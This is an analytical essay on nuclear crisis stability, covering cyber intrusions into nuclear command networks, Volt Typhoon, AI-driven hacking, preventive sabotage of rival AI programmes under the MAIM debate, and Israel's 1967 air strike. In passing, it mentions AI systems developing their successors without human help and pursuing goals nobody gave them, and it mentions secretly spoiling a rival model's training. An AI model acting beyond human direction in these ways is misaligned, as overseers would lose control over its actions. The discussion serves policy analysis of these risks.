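A president who has to decide by noon may also have to judge a rival's plans from code found in a military network. Suppose that on the third day of the island crisis, engineers in the lagging state find foreign software on a computer that relays orders to launcher crews. The leading state may have put it there to get early warning of a launch, or to block the launch order just before attacking. The engineers do not yet know which, or how long the software has been there.

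### The cybersecurity dilemma

In an ordinary security dilemma, a state that only wants to be safe moves troops towards its border, and its neighbour, unable to rule out an invasion, does the same. Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that computer networks make this problem worse, because even states that mean each other no harm will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

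Hackers may need months to find a way into a network and learn how it works, whereas an air force can choose a new target on the day of an attack. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack in wartime therefore has to break in during peacetime. But a state may also break in to defend itself. In the 2000s the US National Security Agency, trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers, entered five of the computers they worked from. According to Buchanan, it found their new tools there, along with information on their future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what China would have thought if it had discovered the operation.

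Foreign troops on a state's soil are usually a clear sign of hostility. A network intrusion is much weaker evidence, because states with peaceful aims also break into foreign networks. These states keep their troops at home, even though troops inside a rival's territory would be well placed to see an invasion coming, because sending them there would itself be an invasion.

Suppose the lagging state's leaders think there is a 10% chance that their rival is preparing to attack. If the rival would be 90% likely to load its bombers when preparing an attack and 10% likely otherwise, seeing loaded bombers should raise the leaders' estimate to 50%. If the rival would be 90% likely to have entered their network when preparing an attack and 80% likely otherwise, finding the intruder should raise it only to 11%.

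A lagging state that finds an intruder in its network learns more about its own weakness than about its rival's intentions. If the intruder can read the launchers' positions, finding it lowers the state's threshold for striking first, as tracking by satellites and drones did, even if its leaders hardly change their view of those intentions.

### Intruders in nuclear command networks

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains why nuclear-armed states would want this access and why discovering it would be so alarming. A satellite can observe a launcher only while passing over it, but an intruder in the network that tracks the launchers could follow them continuously. An intruder could also feed leaders false data or make an attack look like an equipment fault.

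A state may not notice when a rival finds what it has hidden, but if it discovers an intruder in its networks, it knows at once that some of its defences have failed. Analysts may not have time during a crisis to work out what the intruder's software does. Even if they prove that it can only copy data, the rival could send destructive software by the same route until engineers find and close that route.

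People can fear a cyberattack even when no one has broken into their systems. If a command system breaks down because of an old component, its operators may suspect hackers, especially if they would otherwise get the blame.

The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered a break-in to its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. In the island crisis, spying by a third country could look like the leading state's preparation for war.

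An intrusion is hardest to interpret when the same systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which Acton calls entanglement. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either kind of weapon, and the United States has communications and early-warning systems that support both kinds of operation. A cyberattack on air defences could therefore cause the inadvertent escalation that Posen feared from bombing radars, if the software spread further than its designers intended or the air-defence network also carried launch orders.

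The stronger side could make a similar mistake. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton warns that American command systems are vulnerable, as Russian and Chinese ones are. The United States does not expect to lose its whole arsenal in a first strike. But if it thought Russia was interfering with its early-warning system, it might conclude that Russia wanted to blind American missile defences before a nuclear attack. American nuclear policy published in 2018 explicitly allowed a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on command and early-warning systems.

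### Advantages that a state cannot reveal

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) worry more about intrusions that the victim never finds. A state can parade a missile without making it much easier to stop, but a victim that learns of secret access to its network can usually close it. A state therefore cannot threaten to use such access without giving it up, which they call the cyber commitment problem.

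The earlier bargaining example shows how this could lead to war. Suppose the lagging state believes that each side has a 50% chance of winning, while the leading state knows that its secret access has raised its own chance to 85%. As before, the leading state wants at least 70 of the island's 100 points, but the lagging state will concede no more than 65. If the leading state proved it had this access, the lagging state would close it and the odds would return to 50%. The two sides could then make a deal, but the leading state would get at most 65 points. It expects 70 from war, so it has no reason to reveal its access.

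The United States lost such an advantage after a spy in NATO told the Soviets about a secret programme for disrupting their nuclear command, apparently CANOPY WING. The Soviets responded by changing their communications procedures (Lindsay, *Digital Strangelove*, 2020).

Gartzke and Lindsay set out what could happen in a crisis, depending on whether the rival really has access and what the victim believes:

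| What the victim believes | If the rival has access | If the rival has no access |
|---|---|---|
| There is no intruder | War becomes more likely, because only one side knows the true balance | Deterrence is stable |
| There is an intruder it cannot remove | The rival can demand concessions, or the victim feels pressure to fire early | The rival can bluff, or the victim feels pressure to fire early |
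| It has removed an intruder | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

They think the most dangerous pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The weak state might go to the brink of war because it trusts weapons that would not work. If it discovered the intrusion, it might fire early, or it might see that it was weaker than it had thought and accept a compromise.

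### A wargame with 580 players

These arguments are mostly deductive, since there is no public record of a crisis in which one nuclear power disabled another's command network. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to study how people might behave in such a crisis. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a preemptive nuclear strike.

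The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Some teams had an "exploit", a way to attack the neighbour's nuclear command network. Others had a vulnerability, so the neighbour could attack theirs. A third group had both, and a control group had neither. An attack in either direction was highly likely to succeed and would block nuclear launches for an unknown length of time.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
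|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

Teams with only the exploit, whose position resembles the leading state's, were the most likely to use nuclear weapons. The exploit also encouraged counterforce. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these plans, 39 included an attack on the command network, and 19 combined that attack with other means, such as air strikes. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

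Vulnerable teams did not rush to fire. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted their weapons would work. This fits the threshold model, in which a state gains little from firing first if its rival can stop the launch.

More dangerously, the vulnerability led many teams to delegate launch authority to lower commanders or automate the launch to protect their ability to retaliate. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under such an order, a commander who mistook spying software for an attack could start a nuclear war.

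If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% is only about six teams, so the exact rates of nuclear use are uncertain. The teams also had no live opponent to respond to their moves, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The main limitation for Buchanan's argument is that they told vulnerable teams what their neighbour could do, so those teams never had to guess the purpose of an unexplained program found in the middle of a crisis. The game is therefore better evidence about overconfidence in the leading state than about misreading in the lagging one.

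### Volt Typhoon

American officials have had to guess in peacetime whether a network intrusion was preparation for an attack. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state. From mid-2021 the group entered the networks of infrastructure organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with important US military bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that in May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

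By February 2024, American agencies had confirmed intrusions in communications, energy, transport and water systems, according to TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024). The agencies thought the evidence strongly suggested that China was preparing to launch destructive attacks if a major crisis or war broke out, which would endanger Americans and slow the US military's response.

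China's foreign ministry dismissed the 2023 warning as disinformation. A Chinese government computer-security centre later blamed a criminal ransomware group and accused American agencies of inventing the story.

The choice of targets supports the American reading, since a water company has few secrets worth stealing. The US cyber defence agency, CISA (2025), also warned about other Chinese hackers with long-term access to networks around the world, but described their purpose as espionage. Even if Volt Typhoon is preparing for sabotage, that does not show that China plans to start a war, since it may want the option of delaying American forces if they intervene in a conflict over Taiwan. The United States responded by removing the intruders it found and publishing advice on how to detect others. It might have read the same intrusions very differently if Chinese ships had been gathering off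 Taiwan.

The campaign continued after it was exposed. In October 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported new research on a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The hackers used a constantly changing set of hijacked devices to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026).

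Access this hard to remove is an exception to the cyber commitment problem, because China can benefit from American fear of the access without losing all of it. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China wants its hacking apparatus to provide leverage in peacetime as well as disruption in war. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for such exceptions, but their argument should apply better to a nuclear command network, which is probably easier to clear of intruders than hundreds of separate utilities.

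### What AI changes

By 2026, AI models could find serious flaws in widely used software and carry out many of the steps of an intrusion with little human help. As intrusions take less work, they will probably become more common, and more will be discovered during crises. Suppose the lagging state's engineers have a 5% chance of finding any given intruder during a crisis. If five are present, the chance of finding at least one is 23%. With 50, it is 92%. Most of the intruders might be ordinary spies, some from countries outside the dispute, but the lagging state would have to interpret what it found when it most feared an attack.

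AI also helps defenders find intruders and repair flaws, which makes networks safer but could give an attacker a reason to hurry. If defenders have a 1% chance each day of closing a secret route into their network, the route has an even chance of lasting 69 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 10%, that falls to just under a week. Officers in the leading state might then want to use the route before they lose it, like the generals who feared losing track of the launchers.

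Faster analysis could help a victim learn within hours what a piece of software does. A lagging state with weaker AI would benefit less. It might miss most intruders, know it was missing them, and distrust its systems even when they were clean.

AI inside warning and command systems creates another weakness. Schneider explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that modern warning networks have so many sensors that losing one hardly matters, but they send their data to a few large centres where AI helps process it. An intruder could alter the data there without disabling anything. Officers who found some false reports might stop trusting the rest, particularly if they did not understand how the software reached its conclusions. Schneider considers this loss of trust more likely and more dangerous than a cyberattack that shuts down a command centre.

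In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that AI might also help a state hack the systems its rival uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. The state could then use the rival navy's records to find submarines too quiet for any sonar to detect.

### Keeping out of nuclear command networks

Some remedies do not require the rival's cooperation. Acton suggests that armed forces consider not tracking their own mobile launchers once the launchers disperse. Similarly, only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows its position, so a hacker cannot steal that information from headquarters.

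Schneider recommends several command centres and several routes for orders, so that an attacker cannot be confident of blocking them all, although this costs more and makes the system less efficient. Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones makes an accidental attack on nuclear systems less likely, but an attacker who knows that a network is purely nuclear can be surer of what disabling it would achieve. If the network also depends on a few central computers, a deliberate first strike becomes more tempting. Lindsay adds that backup systems deter an attack only if the rival knows about them, and that revealing them is politically difficult.

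States could also avoid entering each other's nuclear command networks. Acton wants the president to decide personally on any American operation that would affect these networks, after considering at least one alternative that would not. Specialists in how foreign leaders think should help assess the risk, because the hackers who plan an operation are not trained to judge how frightening it would look if the other side found it.

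A formal agreement to stay out of nuclear command networks has a partial precedent. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal commercial secrets to help its companies, and in 2018 American counterintelligence officials reported less Chinese hacking than before the agreement. States may be more tempted to break into nuclear command networks than to steal commercial secrets, since most teams in the wargame that had an exploit used it once the neighbour invaded. By staying out, a state would also lose one way of checking that its rival was not about to fire. Entangled systems would make it hard to agree on which networks were off limits.

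Verifying such an agreement would be even harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot confirm that a state has no hidden access to its rival's computers. The leading state would have to open up its hacking operations, and the lagging state would have to let foreigners examine the network it wanted to protect. Schneider and colleagues conclude that governments would have to restrain themselves with no real way to check that their adversaries were doing the same.

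Acton thinks that fear of discovery and retaliation in kind might still enforce an agreement. Suppose a state gains 10 points by secretly breaking the agreement, then loses 30 if it is caught. It will comply only if it thinks its chance of getting caught is above one in three. If the leading state's AI would catch half of the lagging state's intrusions, but the lagging state would catch only a fifth of the leading state's, the agreement would restrain only the lagging state.

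## Attacking early to stop a rival's AI lead

Suppose the island crisis ends without a war. A few months later, the lagging state's intelligence service reports that the leading state can find only 10 of the 60 launchers today but, at the current rate of AI progress, will probably find 54 within three years. Nobody expects an attack this week, so firing the missiles would make no sense. But the lagging state could attack the research that is expected to expose its launchers, by hacking the rival's data centres, cutting off their power or bombing them. This would be a preventive attack, because the lagging state's leaders would be acting on a forecast. The faster they expected AI to progress, the sooner they would have to act.

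### Two speeds

The danger over those three years depends on how fast the leading state turns better AI into a military advantage and how fast the lagging state adapts. Suppose an AI system in the leading state invents a new way to track the lagging state's launchers. Engineers need time to put it into service, while the lagging state has to notice the project and develop a countermeasure. If the countermeasure is ready first, the launchers are never exposed. Otherwise they are exposed from the time the tracking method enters service until the countermeasure is ready.

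| Case | Tracking works from | Lagging state notices | Countermeasure ready | Launchers exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research at its usual speed | Month 60 | Month 12 | Month 48 | No time |
| AI speeds up the leading state only | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 48 | 36 months |
| AI speeds up both states | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |
| AI speeds up the leading state only, and the lagging state notices late | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 60 | 48 months |

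Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to bring military advantages slowly, because people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. This would give the lagging state more time, but similar delays would slow its countermeasures. A state can start using better software for analysing photographs within weeks, while silos take years to build. The leading state could therefore gain an advantage before the lagging state can respond, unless a countermeasure as cheap as netting over the roads is enough.

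Some advantages also fade on their own. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US navy secretary, calls the first-mover advantage in AI-assisted hacking "significant but perishable". An advantage that will fade gives the leading state a reason to use it soon and the lagging state a reason to wait.

The lagging state can launch a preventive attack only after it notices the project and before the tracking works. In the second case, both happen in the same month, so it has no time to attack. If it noticed in month 4 instead, it would have eight months to act. Its countermeasure would be ready in month 40, so without an attack its launchers would be exposed for 28 months. Sabotage that set the project back a year would reduce this to 16 months.

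### Gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations. The one that leads in AI can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The other is permanently behind and can attack the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as a country puts more resources into it, the weaker nation loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If AI improves in sudden jumps, a small lead might become a decisive advantage, and the weaker nation may expect that to harm it more than attacking now would.

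Suppose a lagging state would lose 40 from retaliation if it attacked the leader's AI programme. If it would lose 20 from gradual progress, it should wait, even if that loss is certain and an attack would be sure to prevent it. If it would lose 100 from an abrupt jump, an attack that is sure to work makes sense once its government puts the chance of the jump above 40%. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, that threshold rises to 80%. If the attack is less than 40% likely to work, it never makes sense. So abrupt progress can give the lagging state a strong motive to attack, but only if the attack is likely enough to succeed.

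Pruet and colleagues also describe an in-between case, "spiky" AI, with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. This case probably fits one-sided transparency best, since a sudden improvement in finding launchers could expose a rival while most of the economy hardly changed. However, they note that AI's abilities in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together, so the first state to reach one threshold may be the first to reach many. Mazarr expects progress to stay uneven, so neither side ever faces a rival with an absolute advantage.

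### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low, but thought a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which need not lead to war.

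In the example of the two nations, the decision to attack depends on how much leaders expect to lose if the rival keeps its lead, how sure they are of that loss, whether an attack would prevent it, and how much harm attacking would bring on their own state. Specialists disagree most about the size of the loss. Some expect the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to dominate the world. Fearon doubts this. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI will not make a disarming strike reliable or a defence against nuclear weapons perfect, so even a state with an enormous lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

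Leaders may also doubt that the loss is coming. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. But they also quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A rival government that took this literally might take the threat more seriously.

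An attack might not stop the rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing a data centre would destroy computers but leave the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the software stored elsewhere. A lagging state might do better to steal the rival's models than to destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their development.

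The risk of nuclear war is the best reason to expect restraint. Iraq had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, but the United States and China both have them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a state might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. They also point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Fear of falling behind in AI could therefore make an already dangerous crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

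Burdette and Demelash's second finding implies that the leading state may be the more likely attacker. A state that already has AGI knows that it works, so it can be more certain of what it would lose if a rival caught up. It might also see the rival's programme more clearly and have better means of sabotaging it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which is evidence that a state with a monopoly is not always tempted to attack. But a government that could disable a rival's programme secretly and without bombing would face fewer of the political consequences that discouraged an American attack then.

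### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They expect states to act on this fear by sabotaging any rival's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from secretly spoiling a model's training to physically damaging data centres. They propose using the threat of sabotage as a source of stability, and call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to get far ahead.

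The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to act before a rival has a weapon rather than retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemptive because they regard a state with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to its rivals. By the definitions used here, sabotage years before any expected attack would be preventive.

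Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance which AI projects would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate their responses. Their clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. They also want governments to accept inspections and not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

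RAND researchers have been the proposal's most persistent critics, starting with Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In a later essay, Mazarr repeats their doubt that the threat is credible, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think attacks are feasible because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block chip supply chains for months or years. Both sides may be right, because delaying one project takes far fewer attacks than destroying a country's AI industry. But a short delay helps the lagging state only if it uses the time to adapt.

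The critics also see no obvious moment to attack. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion could finish within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier warning sign if it proved faster. They also argue that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it. The comparison is weakened by the difference in visibility, since a state would easily notice a blackout but might not know that an intelligence recursion had begun inside its rival's data centre.

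Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged. Suppose a state would gain 100 from winning the race and nothing from stopping. If sabotage also left it with nothing, racing would never leave it worse off than stopping, however likely sabotage was. If sabotage also meant losing 20 in wasted investment, the state would race unless it thought the chance of successful sabotage was above 83%.

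Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. It would make the state spend money on protection instead of research and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the state ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn how aggressive it was. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but these benefits fall far short of deterrence. The rivals would still face an aggressive state, now with a well-protected programme, and Hendrycks and Khoja say little about what the rivals should do then beyond considering "sober next steps".

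The RAND researchers worry most about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's AI so anxiously that it attacks by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself causes this fear, with or without their proposal. They are partly right, since the lagging state in the island crisis felt threatened without any doctrine. But a state that plans to sabotage its rival's data centres on short notice has to break into them beforehand, and the rival may discover the intrusion and misread it.

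*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games, then adds risks that build up over time, such as the misuse of AI, its spread to others, or AI systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them. These shared risks could give rivals a reason to cooperate to keep AI from spreading.

MAIM also works less well when transparency is one-sided. It is mutual only if each state can see and damage the other's projects. If the leading state has much better intelligence and network security, it can sabotage the lagging state's AI with little fear of being sabotaged in return. The threat of sabotage would then help preserve the leader's monopoly.

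### Protecting AI instead of threatening it

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy is not meant to win or slow the race to AGI. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

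Mazarr's similar proposal includes dispersing and concealing parts of the AI industry, keeping up with rivals in AI, and promising not to attack their AI industries. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, and a standing threat to strike first would have undermined that peace.

The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic, because rivals could neither see the projects nor stop them. The RAND researchers think exposed data centres invite attack. If a data centre is like a submarine that can only retaliate, protecting it makes both sides safer. But if it is about to produce a way to find all of a rival's submarines, protecting it may frighten the rival into attacking while it still can.

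States could avoid part of this problem by protecting their nuclear forces first. If the lagging state built silos, decoys and better communications, it would lose less when its rival pulled ahead in AI, and so have less reason to attack. In the earlier example, if these measures cut its expected loss from 100 to 35, it would lose more by attacking (40) than by falling behind, even if the attack was certain to work. The leading state could then protect its data centres without frightening its rival as much. For a similar reason, McNamara welcomed Soviet forces that could survive an attack. But Rideout may be harder for a lagging state to copy, because the state would have to develop countermeasures as fast as the leading state develops weapons.

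### Whether a clearer view calms or alarms

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to be calmer if they can see each other's AI projects. Sarah Kreps makes a related argument in a collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that countries in a hurry would do the same. Competitive pressure may also make countries less willing to be open.

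Better information about a rival's AI programme can make an attack more or less likely, depending on how ready leaders already are to attack. Suppose the lagging state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is close to a decisive advantage. It then gets a good view of the rival's programme, which is equally likely to lower that estimate to 10% or raise it to 90%. If an attack has a 50% chance of working, leaders attack only when their estimate is above 80%. They would wait without the new information, which has a 50% chance of leading them to attack. If an attack is sure to work, the threshold falls to 40%. Leaders would then attack without the information, but there is a 50% chance that it reassures them and they hold back.

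Transparency about AI should therefore help most when leaders are already frightened enough to attack, and could do harm when they are uneasy but willing to wait. In early 2026 Mazarr thought Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. If they still see it that way, proof of a sudden American breakthrough would alarm them more than continued uncertainty.

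A state may not be able to judge a rival's AI accurately anyway. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could study the same model and disagree about who was ahead. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. The newsletter Import AI concludes from Burdette and Demelash's study that experts who persuade politicians that AI will change the world may help them prepare for it, but may also convince them that a rival's AI is worth attacking.

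### Promises by the leading state

The leading state could promise not to use its advantage against its rival, but Hendrycks and Khoja think nobody would believe it. They think American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example. The problem, which Fearon and Powell describe, is that a state that becomes stronger has less reason to keep its promises.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China make a more modest promise not to attack each other's AI. He accepts that they trust each other too little for this to solve the problem, but sees it as a basis for further steps. The promise would reassure the leader more than the lagging state, which fears what the leader's AI will make possible. The two governments have begun to talk. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was among the subjects of Xi's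 visit to the White House in September 2026.

States would need less trust if keeping a promise were already in their interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Their argument is more plausible if both countries fear losing control of AI, as in Root's extended model, than if each fears only the other. Even then, each would want to know that its rival was holding back, and verifying this is a separate and difficult problem.

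The leading state could also give up part of its advantage, for example by sharing AI technology or by accepting the agreement on rough equality in Pruet and colleagues' scenario. A smaller step would be to warn its rival early. In the timeline's second case, telling the lagging state about the tracking method in month 0, instead of letting it find out in month 12, would shorten its exposure from 36 months to 24. The warning would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise that gave up nothing, because the leading state would lose a year in which it could have disarmed its rival.

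## Operation Focus: Israel's 1967 strike on Arab air forces

Israel attacked Egypt without warning on the morning of 5 June 1967. Within hours its air force had destroyed most of Egypt's combat aircraft on the ground, and by evening it had also destroyed most of Jordan's and about half of Syria's. The operation, called Focus (*Moked* in Hebrew), opened the Six-Day War, in which Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Few attacks in modern history have come as close to a successful disarming strike. Israel could see its rivals' forces far better than they could see Israel's.

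### The crisis of May 1967

In the second week of May, the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Israel was about to attack Syria. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) describes what followed. On 16 May Egypt asked United Nations peacekeepers to leave the Sinai border, and within a week it had moved 50,000 to 80,000 troops into the peninsula. On 22 May it closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's only outlet to the Red Sea, to Israeli ships. Israel had ordered full mobilisation by then.

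Both sides considered striking first. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded Egypt's forces, reportedly planned a late-May air attack on Israel's airfields, ports, cities and nuclear reactor. Nasser blocked it, perhaps partly because the Soviet Union urged restraint. According to Kurtulus, only one historian, Michael Oren, reports an actual Egyptian decision to attack, and other scholars have strongly criticised that account.

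Israel had good reason to fear such an attack. Its combat aircraft flew from about four airfields, and a 1963 American document, available from the Jewish Virtual Library, noted that Arab airfields were so close that Israel would have little warning. The CIA's *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States*, written on 26 May 1967, estimated that Israel could win control of the air over Sinai in 24 hours if it struck first. If Egypt struck first, Israel would need two or three days and might lose up to half its air force.

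Schelling's rule gives a rough idea of how much this difference mattered. Israel had about 260 jets and lost 46 aircraft in the whole war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. If harm is measured only in aircraft, and an Egyptian first strike would have destroyed 130, Israel had reason to strike once it put the chance of an attack above 35%. In *Who Would Win a War?*, Ginsburgh (1967), a White House aide, thought the CIA's figure too high and suggested losses of a quarter to a third. At a quarter, or 65 aircraft, the threshold rises to 71%. Israel's leaders could not know that they would lose only 46 aircraft, and they cared about much more than aircraft, but a modest disagreement about one estimate could have determined whether they struck first.

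### What Israel knew and how it used it

By 1962, Israel's air force commander was already planning an operation to shut down enemy air forces, according to *Operation Moked (1967)* (2018), the Israeli military's own account. Israeli officers studied the Soviet doctrine that Arab armies followed and received "rivers of information" about their forces, according to The Algemeiner's *The Six-Day War* (2020). By December 1966, Israeli aircraft were entering Egyptian airspace daily and had flown over Cairo several times. Israel also had a MiG-21, Egypt's best fighter, obtained from Iraq.

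Israel's most useful knowledge was of the Egyptian forces' daily routine. They were most alert at sunrise, when an attack seemed most likely. Israel attacked at 8:45 Cairo time. Jones (1996) explains in *Israeli Air Superiority in the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* that the dawn patrols had landed by then and senior commanders, who usually reached their offices at nine, were still on the road.

Israel had also shaped what the Egyptians expected to see. For two years, large groups of Israeli aircraft had flown out over the Mediterranean in the morning, dropped below Egyptian radar coverage and gone home. On 5 June they took the usual route at the usual time, but after dropping below radar coverage they turned into the Nile Delta and attacked from the west, while Egypt's defences faced north-east. Pilots had orders not to use their radios, even if they had to eject.

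Parked aircraft are easy to destroy but can take off within minutes, so the Israelis bombed the runways first. The National Interest's *How Israel's Air Force Really Won the Six-Day War* describes a bomb with a parachute that slowed its fall and a rocket that then drove it into the concrete. Some bombs had fuses that delayed the explosion for hours, which hindered repairs. With the runways broken, the aircraft could not take off, so Israel's information about their locations stayed current and its pilots could return to strafe them. An attacker hunting missile trucks has no comparable way to hold them in place.

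CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces* (1967) gives less credit to secret weapons. It attributes the success largely to "standard weapons, skillful flying, and excellent intelligence", and finds that ordinary cannon fire could explain the damage to the aircraft. The intelligence was not perfect, though. A Royal Australian Air Force summary credits Israel with telling dummy aircraft from real ones, but the CIA's analysts were less sure. The dummies looked undamaged, but a cannon round that sets a fuelled aircraft on fire does little to a dummy, so Israeli pilots may have shot at both.

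### Aircraft destroyed

In *Operation Moked*, a base-by-base reconstruction, Cooper and Baker (2003) count 170 Israeli aircraft in the first wave. Jones writes that Israel kept only 12 to defend its airspace. Ground crews could refuel and rearm an aircraft in under eight minutes, and some aircraft reportedly flew eight sorties in a day. The average was about two or three, since Israel had roughly 200 combat aircraft and flew about 1,000 sorties in the first two days. According to the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century*, Israel attacked 25 airfields on the first day: 18 in Egypt, five in Syria and two in Jordan.

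Jones gives approximate losses for the first two days:

| Country | Combat aircraft before the war | Combat aircraft lost | Transports and helicopters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 450 | 274 | 44 |
| Syria | 106 | 54 | 5 |
| Jordan | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| Iraq | 182 | 21 | 2 |

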